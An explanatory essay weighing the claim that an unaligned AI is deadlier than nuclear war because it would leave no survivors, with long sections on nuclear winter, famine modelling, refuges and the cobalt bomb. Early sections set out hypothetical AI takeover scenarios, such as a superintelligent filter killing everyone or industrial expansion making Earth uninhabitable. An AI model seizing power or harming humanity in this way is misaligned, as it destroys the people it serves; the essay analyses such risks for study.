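# Could an unaligned AI be more dangerous than nuclear war? The argument that human-caused disasters leave survivors

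## The argument and its five premises

Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear war, and some consider AI the greater threat. One reason they give is that a nuclear war would probably leave some people alive who could rebuild, while an AI that had defeated humanity in pursuit of its own goals might leave no survivors.

Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the argument briefly in a March 2014 interview with The Next Web, *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all*. Armstrong said a nuclear war itself would kill a fairly small part of the world's population, and fallout slightly more. Nuclear winter, the years of cold and darkness that come when soot from burning cities reaches the upper atmosphere, might bring the total to 90 or 95%, or 99% on extreme assumptions. Armstrong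 thought it was very hard to get from there to killing everyone, and thought the same of pandemics. But if AI had killed 95% of people, "the remaining 5% would be extinguished soon after".

If a nuclear war and an unaligned AI each killed 95% of people, the war's missiles would be spent and its soot would slowly clear, but the AI would still be running, with whatever aim led it to kill. So the argument depends less on destructive power than on whether the cause of the disaster persists.

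Armstrong's percentages are loose. He also told a newspaper, in Metro US's *Will the rise of artificial intelligence mean the end of civilization?*, that nuclear war, epidemics and super-volcanoes could "really easily" kill 95%. Pamlin and Armstrong's *Twelve risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), a report published a year later for the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm, is much more careful about the direct toll. Even if a war killed everyone in Europe, Russia and the United States, which some studies found physically impossible, the toll would be under two billion. A toll near 95% would therefore require a nuclear winter and the famine after it. On AI, the report is as stark as the interviews, and its executive summary describes extremely intelligent AI as a unique risk because "extinction is more likely than lesser impacts".

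Comparing AI with nuclear war became common in AI policy in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories wanted governments everywhere to work on preventing extinction by AI as they do on "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Policy writers still cite the statement, for example in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The statement is weaker than Armstrong's claim, because it lists AI alongside nuclear war without ranking the two and leaves open whether a nuclear war could itself cause extinction.

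### Terms

An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, in ways that matter to people. It need not be hostile. Armstrong gave The Next Web an example he admitted was silly, an email filter whose only goal was to stop viruses. If the filter were superhumanly intelligent, it might kill everyone and shut down every computer, because then nobody would send viruses.

The filter in that story is an optimiser, a system that searches for actions that bring about a preferred outcome and works around obstacles to it. A chess program is a harmless example, since it looks for another line of attack if one is blocked. Superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Miles reports in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a slightly stricter definition,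 which covers every field, and thinks superintelligence may be a bigger danger than nuclear war. In an AI takeover, unaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world against human wishes.

People use "the end of humanity" for several different outcomes, and the differences matter a good deal here. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three:

- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anybody lived through it.
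- Irreversible civilisational collapse: people survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment: people permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and any realistic way of getting it back. They might still be numerous and well off.

All three are existential catastrophes, events that end humanity or permanently destroy most of what its future could have been. This broad definition is common. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* also counts an "equally permanent and severe disempowerment" as existential. The argument about survivors requires that AI could kill everyone, so showing that it could cause an existential catastrophe is not enough. Some forecasters, however, define extinction more loosely, as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

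### The premises

Armstrong's few sentences contain at least five separate claims.

1. Human-caused disasters leave survivors. There is a ceiling, short of everyone, on how many people such a disaster can kill.
2. The survivors last and recover. Enough of them get through the aftermath to have descendants, and the descendants rebuild.
3. An unaligned AI could reach or outlast every survivor.
4. It would do so, on purpose or as a side effect.
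5. Killing everyone is much worse than killing nearly everyone.

Premises 1 and 2 are about human disasters, and the second is probably the more fragile. Pamlin and Armstrong see only one way nuclear war could lead to extinction, and it requires premise 2 to fail. The aftermath would leave society too broken to recover before something else, such as a pandemic, killed the survivors. In *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of the field, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) similarly concludes that a nuclear war looks unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with the next threat.

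Premise 3 is about what the AI could do, and premise 4 is about what it would do. One objection to both is that an AI in control of the world would have no reason to hunt down a few thousand people in the Arctic. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a current version of the argument, largely grants this and relies on side effects instead. A superintelligence with no rivals could keep expanding its industry until factories and power plants covered the land or their waste heat overheated the planet. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the same mechanism and says that most goals such a system might have would require a great deal of energy and computing equipment. Premise 3 includes the word "outlast" because an AI that could make the planet uninhabitable and wait would not need to find anyone.

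Premise 4 also depends on the AI's goals leaving people out. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how public speakers reason about AI risk, found 12 speakers who argued from misaligned superintelligence to the elimination of humanity, partly on the grounds that most possible goals have no place for humans. That may well be true, but it takes a further argument to show that a particular AI would have such goals, because developers train systems on human writing and human approval rather than drawing goals at random from all possible ones. Armstrong himself told The Next Web that an AI with a strict rule against letting humans die might entomb everyone ten kilometres underground, in concrete bunkers, on feeding drips. That would be an existential catastrophe on any definition, but premise 4 would be false because nobody would have died.

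According to AISafety.info, people also survive if nobody builds a superintelligence, if its makers align it or keep it under control, if someone stops a takeover partway, or perhaps if the AI cares about people just a little. The remaining claim is strong but narrow, since it covers an AI that wins completely and cares only about something alien to us.

Premise 5 is a moral claim. Its best-known defence is the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Without premise 5, the other four show only that AI is more likely than nuclear war to kill the last few per cent of people, which is a small difference in the number of deaths.

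### Three readings of the ceiling

Premise 1 is easy to accept too quickly, because "a human-caused disaster can't kill everyone" might mean that no such disaster has done so, that nobody could kill everyone with present weapons, or that nobody ever could.

No human-caused disaster has ever killed everyone, but that is almost worthless as evidence because nobody would be around to notice if one had. Pamlin and Armstrong concede in an endnote that such an event cannot have a precedent, so anyone studying it needs models. The lack of precedent isn't reassuring about AI either. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts it, a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

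Of the five premises, only the claim about present weapons can be tested with climate models and warhead counts. It also applies only to the weapons of its time. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a peak of more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023, so what "present weapons" can do has changed a lot within one lifetime. He expects further breakthroughs to make more devastating weapons possible, and suspects that the greatest direct risk of extinction comes from technologies nobody has developed yet.

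Evidence about present arsenals does not establish the far stronger claim that people could never kill everyone. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were the first to face this question seriously. Edward Teller's rough calculations suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end human life. The follow-up study, LA-602, concluded that Teller was wrong, but called further work "highly desirable". Humanity was safe because of a fact about one particular reaction, not because of a general rule that human inventions leave survivors.

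Armstrong compares the weapons of 2014 with an AI that nobody had built, and the reading about present weapons is enough to support that comparison. Anyone who thinks AI is worse in kind than anything people could do to each other has to defend the strongest reading, or else compare future AI with future weapons, where the difference in danger is much smaller.

The reason human-caused disasters leave survivors also matters. If it is that hardly anyone wants to kill everyone, or that no army would spend decades searching islands for the last few families, an AI might not share those limits. But if the limit is physical, say because no amount of soot would ruin every fishing coast, it would also apply to an AI using the same weapons, and premise 3 would depend on the AI having some other means.

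### The last fraction

About 8.3 billion people are alive in late 2026. A minimum viable population, the smallest group likely to sustain itself over many generations, might be a few thousand; the table uses 5,000.

| Share of people who die | People still alive | Groups of 5,000 they could form |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million | 166,000 |
| 95% | 415 million | 83,000 |
| 99% | 83 million | 16,600 |
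| 99.99% | 830,000 | 166 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | 1 |

Armstrong's extreme case for nuclear war, in which 99% of people die, leaves about as many survivors as live in Germany. To bring the total below 5,000, a disaster would have to kill roughly 99.99994% of humanity. The people still alive at that stage are also the ones who were hardest to reach, so each further reduction is likely to be harder than the one before, even though it kills far fewer people.

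When a disaster has killed almost everyone, where the survivors are matters more than the percentage killed. If deaths fell evenly, a disaster that killed 99.9999% of people would leave ten in a city of ten million, with no power, few skills between them and no way to find the survivors of the next city. The 8,300 survivors worldwide would be numerous enough for a viable population, but too scattered to form one. If the disaster instead missed a single well-stocked island of 8,300 people, the species would have a fair chance. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise argues that a catastrophe has to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave the remainder unable to support themselves or reproduce. He calls this "a very high bar", even for several disasters in combination.

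An AI that fought humanity with nuclear weapons and disease would also face 830,000 scattered survivors after killing 99.99% of people. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an AI-driven process that devastated global institutions would still need an additional mechanism to eliminate the survivors. When Armstrong said that the last 5% would die "soon after", he was assuming premises 3 and 4.

### Worse if it happens, or a greater risk

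Suppose all five premises are true. AI takeover would then be worse than nuclear war if it happened. Whether it is the greater risk depends also on how likely each one is:

$$P(\text{everyone dies from } X) = P(X) \times P(\text{everyone dies} \mid X)$$

The argument about survivors concerns only the last factor, the conditional chance of extinction. The climate scientist Luke Oman once estimated this chance at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for a severe nuclear winter. Sienicki and Sienicki also multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that it becomes existential, but they add a separate term for outcomes without a catastrophe, such as a slow loss of control.

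People often confuse the two factors. In a public question session in May 2014, Sandberg (2014), a colleague of Armstrong's, estimated humanity's natural extinction risk at around one in a million per year and judged the risk from nuclear war many times higher, because there had been at least one close call in 69 years. But a close call is evidence about how often wars might start, which is a separate factor from whether such a war would kill everyone. Figures for AI also depend on assumptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task.

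Pamlin and Armstrong's report gives a 5% chance over 100 years of a nuclear war bad enough to threaten civilisation, and a 0.005% chance of one that ends in extinction or in a collapse without recovery. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a war that threatens civilisation would end that way. The report treats these figures as placeholders, but they are good enough to illustrate the comparison with AI. If an AI takeover were certain to kill everyone, it would need only a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening to match nuclear war as a threat to humanity's existence. Armstrong told Metro that he could not put the chance of an AI disaster below 1%, which is 200 times that threshold.

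Counting expected deaths gives a different answer. A 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills two billion people comes to 100 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance of an AI that kills all 8.3 billion comes to 83 million. On these numbers nuclear war is the slightly greater risk, and anyone who still ranks AI first is relying on premise 5.

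## A full-scale nuclear war and its survivors

With present weapons, a war between the United States and Russia would be the hardest test of premises 1 and 2. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. Some 4,012 warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. The two countries own roughly 8,100 of the stockpiled warheads, or about 83%. New START, the last treaty that limited their arsenals, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

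Neither side would be likely to fire its whole arsenal. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by the US Congress, assumes that a country at war would use half its stockpile and keep the rest to defend itself against others. Its largest scenario has 2,000 detonations. The best-known recent climate study uses 4,400, which is just over half of what the United States and Russia could use, but more than all nine nuclear powers have deployed. Most of the figures below are therefore for a war close to the worst that today's arsenals could produce.

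### Blast, fire and fallout

A common estimate is that a 4,400-warhead war with targets in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and Western Europe would directly kill 360 million people, about 4% of those now alive.

In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, Ladish considers blast, radiation and climate, and puts the chance of extinction from a full-scale war below 1%. For blast, Ladish assumes 14,000 warheads of one megaton each, about ten times the likely average yield, and counts everyone as dead in the zone where ordinary houses collapse. These zones add up to 2.17 million km², compared with 10.2 million km² of urban land, so the blasts would not cover all urban land even if the warheads were spread out to reach as many people as possible.

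That comparison overstates how much of the planet is urban. It puts cities at 2% of the whole surface, oceans included, when they cover perhaps a third of that share or less. But the assumption about yield is a bigger error in the other direction. At 100 kilotons apiece, today's 12,187 warheads would flatten something like 400,000 km², an area about the size of California and 0.3% of the world's land. Ladish makes a simpler and better point, that nuclear powers threaten each other and a war between them would cause no explosions in most of Africa and South America.

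Fallout is harder to dismiss. Using generous assumptions, Ladish estimates 112 million km² of dangerous fallout, three quarters of the world's land area, and accepts that in principle this might cover every settlement. With realistic yields the area shrinks to perhaps 10 million km², about 7% of the land. Wind would also spread the fallout very unevenly. Radiation in even the worst places would drop to survivable levels within weeks, so people could wait it out under a few feet of earth. Damaged reactors and spent fuel would contaminate land for much longer, but only within a few hundred kilometres.

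Nobody seems to have a good modern estimate of worldwide deaths from fallout. Congress did not include fallout in the National Academies' remit, and the main famine model does not include it either. In 1979 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a Soviet attack on American missile silos would kill 2 to 20 million Americans, mostly through fallout. A worldwide toll in the tens of millions is therefore plausible, which would fit Armstrong's remark that fallout would kill slightly more people than the war itself.

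### Soot and cold

Nuclear winter depends on a sequence of events, all of which have to happen. Warheads set cities on fire, and some of the fires merge into firestorms, whose rising hot air carries soot up to about 10 km. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air and makes it rise into the stratosphere, taking the soot with it. No rain falls there to wash the soot out, so it spreads around the world and stays for years. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) gives a small-scale example of part of this process, a 2017 forest fire in British Columbia whose smoke warmed the surrounding air by about 7 °C and rose from 12 km to more than 20 km within a few weeks.

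*Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) was the first study of the problem to use a model that simulated the atmosphere and the ocean together. It put 150 teragrams (Tg), or 150 million tonnes, of smoke into the air over the United States and Russia during one week in May and simulated the next ten years. The world's average surface temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C and stayed that low for years. (At the depth of the last ice age it was about 5 °C below today's.) Rain and snow decreased by 45%. Summers cooled by more than 20 °C over large parts of North America and by more than 30 °C over much of Eurasia, and in Ukraine the daily minimum stayed below freezing for more than two years. After a decade the world was still 4 °C colder than before. A second run with 50 Tg produced about half the cooling over a similar period.

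Coupe and colleagues repeated the 150 Tg case in a more detailed model that let soot particles stick together, as they would in reality. Bigger particles fall sooner, so the soot decayed with a characteristic time of 3.5 years instead of 4.6. But the clumps also block light well, and the first few years were worse than in the earlier simulation. A year after the war, the temperature was 9.5 °C below normal. Sunlight at the surface stayed below 40% of normal for three years and returned to normal about ten years after the war, when the temperature was within about 1 °C of its old level.

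For premise 1, the climate's recovery matters at least as much as the depth of the cold. People have to get through a terrible decade rather than a permanent change, and the darkness is never total. Coupe and colleagues compare their results with the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, which put far more soot into the air and cut sunlight well below the level at which photosynthesis in the sea largely stops. In their simulated war, the darkest places were parts of the polar regions, which got less than 5% of normal summer light.

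Neither team calculated how much soot a war would produce. In the 2007 study, 150 Tg of soot corresponded to the use of every nuclear weapon in the world, about 5,000 megatons. Coupe and colleagues took their figure from *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Physics Today, 2008), which estimated 180 Tg from 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, and rounded it down to 150 Tg. Those warheads total 440 megatons, so the two studies use the same amount of soot for wars whose explosive power differs by a factor of about eleven.

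The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since the soot comes from cities, and a few thousand warheads on the densest ones might burn most of the available fuel. If so, much larger arsenals would not produce proportionally more soot, and an AI that launched today's weapons would face the same limit. But the agreement between the two models is about the effects of 150 Tg of soot, so it isn't evidence that a war would produce that much.

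### Famine

Most of the people who die in a nuclear winter starve. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a survey of the field for a United Nations panel, takes its famine estimate from a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, who fed simulated weather into one model of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and another of sea fisheries. After a war that produces 150 Tg of soot, calories from the four crops fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish catches fall less, but wild sea fish normally supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories. The food supply falls by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China, and by about 65% in India.

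In the model, which uses 2010 population figures, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied have nothing to eat by the end of the second year, or 5.1 billion if households stop wasting food. Many of the 360 million people the explosions kill would otherwise have starved, so adding the two figures counts some people twice. Depending on this overlap and on household waste, the war and famine kill between 76% and 85% of people, leaving 1 billion to 1.6 billion alive.

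So the most detailed model of a very bad war falls short of the 90 or 95% that Armstrong suggested. The gap could close after the second year, because harvests are still getting worse at that point. But even a tenth of today's grain harvest would feed more than a billion people if it reached them, since the world harvests close to 3 billion tonnes a year and a person can live on about 220 kg. Rutgers' *Nuclear Winter Would Threaten Nearly Everyone on Earth* reports that Alan Robock, who worked on both climate studies, said famine would threaten nearly all of the world's people. That is compatible with these numbers, because people threatened by famine may not starve.

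The famine model's assumptions push the toll in both directions. Some of them make it too high:

- International trade in food stops completely.
- Farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places.
- Nobody turns to greenhouses, seaweed or other foods that need little sunlight.

Other assumptions make the estimated death toll too low. The model assumes that each country gives a survival ration to as many people as its food can support and nothing to anyone else. This minimises deaths, whereas a country that divided too little food equally could lose everyone. The model also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser. According to Jehn, losing fertiliser, pesticides and similar supplies could cut harvests by up to 70%, and some of that loss would add to the damage from the cold.

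A few years of adaptation would greatly reduce the toll. Jehn describes a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues in which trade continues and countries quickly move crops to warmer places and scale up foods such as seaweed and protein from bacteria. In that study, many of the famine deaths, perhaps all, are preventable. Jehn wrote the survey with help from ALLFED, an organisation that develops such foods, so some optimism is to be expected. But Jehn also acknowledges that the world stores only about nine months of food, that other work finds even a smaller war would severely disrupt trade, and that nobody has good data on how crops grow in such weak light. The obstacles seem to be mainly political.

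Published estimates of famine deaths from the same 150 Tg of soot run from almost none to more than five billion. This range matters a great deal for judging how bad a nuclear war would be, but much less for judging whether it would cause extinction. Humanity would survive as long as adaptation worked somewhere, even without the cooperation across most of the world needed to save five billion people.

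### How much would burn

The main scientific challenge to nuclear winter comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues simulated both the fires and the climate after a war in which India and Pakistan each use fifty 15-kiloton weapons. The fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority of it never rose above about 12 km, and the weather soon removed it. Significant effects on global temperature lasted no more than five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

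The team also simulated 5 Tg of soot starting in the upper troposphere and found much the same cooling as earlier studies. The two sides therefore broadly agree on how soot at that height would affect the climate, but disagree about whether burning cities would send it there.

Ladish finds the Los Alamos side more convincing and expects that its methods would show far less cooling in a US–Russia war too. That's a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates from a hundred small bombs to thousands of larger ones, and the Los Alamos team had not published a simulation of the larger war when Ladish wrote. Jehn complains that other researchers cannot easily get the team's data and code to check the result.

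*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, falls between the two positions. It covers the same India–Pakistan war and, as ZME Science summarises it, finds 1 to 1.5 °C of global cooling if the fires are in dense city centres and almost none if they are in suburbs. The first result is close to what Robock's group had found. The cooling depends heavily on the amount of fuel per square metre, which people could measure.

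Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists' views divide by employer. Universities and civilian agencies mostly find severe cooling, while the weapons laboratories, whose work depends on nuclear weapons remaining usable, mostly play it down. This argument has some merit, though the Livermore result does not fit the pattern very well, and an interest in the outcome doesn't make a fire simulation wrong. Jehn notes that the civilian side consists of a small number of researchers, many of whom rely on the same underlying simulations, and that critics have accused Robock's group of making overly pessimistic assumptions.

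The National Academies' committee did no modelling and took neither side. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how countries would use their weapons, how modern cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond, and that the uncertainty grows with each step from the explosions to the famine. According to Jehn, published views on the fires alone range from nuclear winter being impossible to it being guaranteed. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

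The choice of targets may matter as much as the fires. Most missile silos stand among fields and grassland, which contain far less fuel than a city. One rough calculation for a US–Russia war aimed mainly at military targets gives about 30 Tg of smoke, with about a one in nine chance of more than 50 Tg.

Most of these uncertainties are reasons to think extinction is less likely. Critics of nuclear winter think 150 Tg is too high. Robock and colleagues cite an older range that went up to 290 Tg, but it dates from when arsenals were several times larger. Anyone asking whether today's weapons could kill everyone can therefore take 150 Tg as a pessimistic case and consider what would happen to the last survivors.

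### Oman's estimate and the Toba eruption

Luke Oman, who had helped to run the 2007 simulation, answered that question with an estimate of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Ladish reports that the researcher Carl Shulman had asked him about the simulation's 150 Tg case.

Oman reasoned from the eruption of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, roughly 70,000 years ago. It was the closest precedent Oman knew of for such a rapid change in climate, and people survived it, though their numbers may have fallen severely. Eruptions of that size must also have happened many times over tens of millions of years without wiping out humanity's ancestors. If each one had carried a large risk of extinction, those ancestors would probably have died out long ago.

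The argument also relied on where the soot would go. A US–Russia war would put most of it over the Northern Hemisphere, whereas the Toba eruption, near the equator, probably affected both hemispheres more evenly. Oman put the chance of a materially worse climate than after Toba at 20 to 30% for the north, but only 1 to 5% for the south. Extinction would require everyone to die, so the southern estimate is the relevant one. Oman expected people in places like New Zealand to live on fish and poor harvests, with little or no fuel or fertiliser.

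These numbers imply a high chance that some people would survive even if the south fared worse than after Toba. Suppose extinction could happen only in that case. Even with the figures that make extinction most likely (a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction overall and a 1% chance of the south faring that badly), the chance that everyone would die in that case is only 1%.

Oman acknowledged that this was a first attempt at an estimate climate scientists don't normally make. Two colleagues who also replied would say only that the chance was very low or close to zero. Oman was unsure how big the step is from a disaster that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone, and thought it made a big difference whether the cause was a pulse that faded after several years or something constant. The argument about AI relies on the same distinction.

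The largest doubt was about Toba, because later work had suggested that the eruption cooled the world less than Oman had assumed. If a smaller shock had still brought humanity close to extinction, people would be more fragile than the estimate implied, and the risk from 150 Tg would be significantly higher.

The evidence since then has mostly gone against a near-extinction at Toba. Archaeologists in South Africa and Ethiopia have found microscopic glass from the eruption at sites where people lived both before and after it. Mud from the bottom of Lake Malawi shows no sharp cooling in East Africa at the time. Geneticists now usually explain the low genetic diversity of people outside Africa by the small size of the groups that left the continent, rather than by the eruption.

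This removes Oman's particular worry, but it also weakens the original argument. If Toba barely changed the climate where most people lived, their survival is little evidence that people could survive a drop of 9 °C. The argument from the Southern Hemisphere doesn't depend on Toba, and is now the better reason for a low estimate.

It is harder to say how low the risk is, because figures like 1 in 100,000 are very sensitive to the chance of a mistake in the reasoning. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this whole approach is badly wrong and the true risk is 10%, that possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the estimate, as much as Oman's upper figure. Ladish's "below 1%" is easier to defend, but it is a much weaker claim, since it allows a risk a thousand times higher than Oman's lower figure.

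### Islands and the smallest viable population

New Zealand has about 5.3 million people. If 99.9% of them died, the remaining 5,300 would still slightly exceed the range that Oman used for a minimum viable population, 1,000 to 5,000. A nuclear winter would have to leave fewer survivors than that in New Zealand and in every other habitable place before low numbers alone put humanity at risk.

Any such minimum is rough, because it depends on how long the group has to last and how much bad luck it has. Conservation biologists have an old rule of thumb that about 50 breeding adults are enough to avoid serious inbreeding for a while, and about 500 are enough to maintain genetic variety in the long run. New Zealand's first Māori settlers probably numbered in the hundreds, so a few hundred healthy people with good land can evidently do well. Even a few thousand survivors might not if they were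 starving and their land was bad.

Islands in the south have advantages in a nuclear winter because they are far from the likely targets, the ocean around them cools less than land, and their people can fish. Boyd and Wilson (2023) looked for island nations that could still feed themselves after a severe loss of sunlight, and compared how resilient their societies were. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu ranked highest. Jehn also lists work on how well frost-resistant crops could feed New Zealand.

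According to the same research, farming on islands often runs on imported fuel, and New Zealand would lose access to many medicines if trade collapsed. These shortages would kill many people and could end modern life on the islands within a few years. It is much harder to see how they would kill everybody, because people farmed and fished there before they had diesel or antibiotics.

The 2022 famine model may be too optimistic about Australia. It is one of very few countries in the model that can still feed its people after 150 Tg of soot enters the atmosphere, but wheat then supplies nearly half of their calories. The model treats all wheat as spring wheat, which grows well in Australia's simulated weather, so the outlook for the largest refuge depends on how the model treats this crop. Australia and New Zealand would also probably receive many refugees from Asia, who would need a share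 of the available food.

There could also be survivors outside Australia. Some farming would probably remain possible near the equator, where Ladish puts the cooling in the 2007 simulation at about 5 °C. Food stores that would last a whole country for months would last a small group for years, if it could seize and defend them. For no one to survive, several quite different means of survival would have to fail in many places at once. That is the main reason to think premise 1 holds for today's nuclear weapons.

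### Extinction generations later

Premise 2 could still be false, because a billion people might survive the famine and their descendants might die out anyway. Pamlin and Armstrong worried about this possibility, as did ÓhÉigeartaigh.

The best case that a nuclear war could eventually cause human extinction runs roughly as follows. The war destroys the industries of the Northern Hemisphere, and the survivors elsewhere lose the machines, fuel and medicines they used to import. Over a generation or two, the remaining equipment wears out and the people who understood it die. The population falls to whatever hand farming can support. Earlier generations have already dug up the coal, oil and ore that were easiest to reach, so nobody can repeat the Industrial Revolution the way it first happened. Humanity then stays poor and scattered for thousands of years, until an epidemic, an eruption or another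 war kills everyone who is left.

Small societies have disappeared in a similar way. Norse farmers settled Greenland in about 985 and never numbered more than a few thousand. They relied on ships from Europe, and they were gone by the late fifteenth century, after the climate had turned colder and trade had dwindled. Some of them may have left Greenland, but the last people on Earth would have nowhere else to go.

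One reply is that a long wait is not very dangerous by itself. Sandberg estimated the natural extinction risk at around one in a million per year. At that rate, 10,000 years without industry would add a risk of about 1%. Estimates of this kind rest mainly on humanity's record of survival, and nearly all of that record comes from people without modern technology, so losing it need not make the rate much higher. Humans lasted some 300,000 years without it, often in small numbers. For a delayed extinction to be likely, the survivors of a nuclear war would need to be far more fragile than people in the Stone Age.

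Survivors might struggle to feed themselves for a time, because most people alive today could not live off wild land, and a hunter-gatherer's skills take years to learn. But hundreds of millions of people still farm small plots largely by hand, many of them in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere. Small, isolated groups can also survive for a long time. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia around 10,000 years ago, and a few thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians lived there without outside contact for some 400 generations, until Europeans arrived. Their number was about the size of a minimum viable population.

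The argument about fuel and ore is stronger, because a shortage could prevent recovery even if humanity survives, and a permanent collapse would count as an existential catastrophe. But the shortage is easy to exaggerate. Ruined cities would contain enormous amounts of refined steel and copper, and Australia has some of the world's largest surface coal mines. Survivors would also have books, domesticated crops and the knowledge that engines and vaccines are possible, none of which the first farmers started with.

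In the 2022 famine model, about a billion people survive, roughly as many as were alive in 1800, when the Industrial Revolution was already under way. Even Armstrong's extreme case of 99% dead would leave 83 million people, roughly the world's population 3,000 years ago. It seems unlikely that so many people, on several continents, would all fail to rebuild before something else killed them. The case for a delayed extinction would be much stronger if every survivor were on one or two islands.

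Recovery is also dangerous, because people who rebuild an industrial civilisation will eventually be able to build nuclear weapons again, and perhaps worse ones. Over the long run, this may well be a greater threat to the survivors' descendants than slowly dying out. The size of the threat depends on what weapons people can make.

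## Weapons meant to kill everyone: the cobalt bomb and the doomsday machine

States built today's nuclear weapons to use against each other, so if people in New Zealand survived a nuclear war, one reason would be that nobody had aimed at them. Their survival would not show whether human-caused disasters leave survivors because of a physical limit or only because nobody has tried to kill everyone.

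### Szilard's cobalt bomb

The idea of a bomb that could kill everyone reached the public on 26 February 1950, less than a month after Truman announced US plans to develop the hydrogen bomb. In *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), the transcript of a radio discussion among four scientists, the physicist Hans Bethe worried that a large number of ordinary hydrogen bombs might poison the air. His fellow physicist Leo Szilard replied that a deliberate attempt would need far fewer. A hydrogen bomb releases neutrons, and most natural elements become radioactive when they absorb them. A product that stayed radioactive for about five years would have time to spread around the world and settle as dust. Szilard calculated that 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would be enough to kill everyone.

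In a note to the transcript in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950), Szilard gave radioactive cobalt as an example, and the idea has been called the cobalt bomb ever since. He assumed that the dust would spread evenly over the Earth's surface, exposing a person to about 10,000 roentgens, a unit of radiation exposure, by the time the cobalt had decayed. A dose of 1,000 roentgens kills if received quickly, but it takes more to kill someone over several years. Szilard acknowledged that waste might raise the amount of hydrogen needed to 10,000 tons. He thought the United States could accumulate that much in ten years without much strain, though suitable raw materials might run short.

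Fusing even 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would release at least 10,000 megatons, about twice the 2007 nuclear winter study's figure for the explosive power of all the world's nuclear weapons.

Harrison Brown, the chemist who chaired the discussion, asked whether any nation would do this rather than accept defeat. Szilard didn't know, but he expected that a country losing a long war might threaten it, and that its enemy would not dare to assume the threat was a bluff. Brown also pointed out that killing everyone this way would be easier than killing only the enemy, because an attacker who wanted to spare its own people would have to control where the wind took the dust. With most weapons, the last survivors are the hardest to kill. Szilard's calculation seemed to avoid that difficulty only because it assumed that the dust would reach everyone equally.

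The broadcast annoyed David Lilienthal, who had just retired as head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He attacked "oracles of annihilation" who spread hopelessness and might give the Russians ideas. Szilard answered that Lilienthal had called the scientists' statements frightening but not untrue. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that many scientists feared a public panic over exaggerated accounts of the bomb.

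### Uneven fallout

James Arnold of the University of Chicago then studied whether such a weapon was practical. He thought it might be possible to come close to killing everyone, according to the newspaper story *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, whose headline overstates his view. Doing so would take perhaps five or ten years and cost $4 billion to $40 billion, or very roughly $55 billion to $550 billion in today's money. Arnold doubted that anyone could kill humanity "to the last man", and he saw no immediate danger because the burden was so great.

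Szilard's own figures help explain the doubt. Radioactive cobalt loses half its strength every 5.3 years, so the dust would deliver only about 1,200 of the 10,000 roentgens in the first year. Where the dust was a tenth as thick as average, the first year's dose would be about 120 roentgens. That would cause many cancers and harm fertility but would not kill most people, and anyone who spent much of the day behind thick walls would receive a fraction of it.

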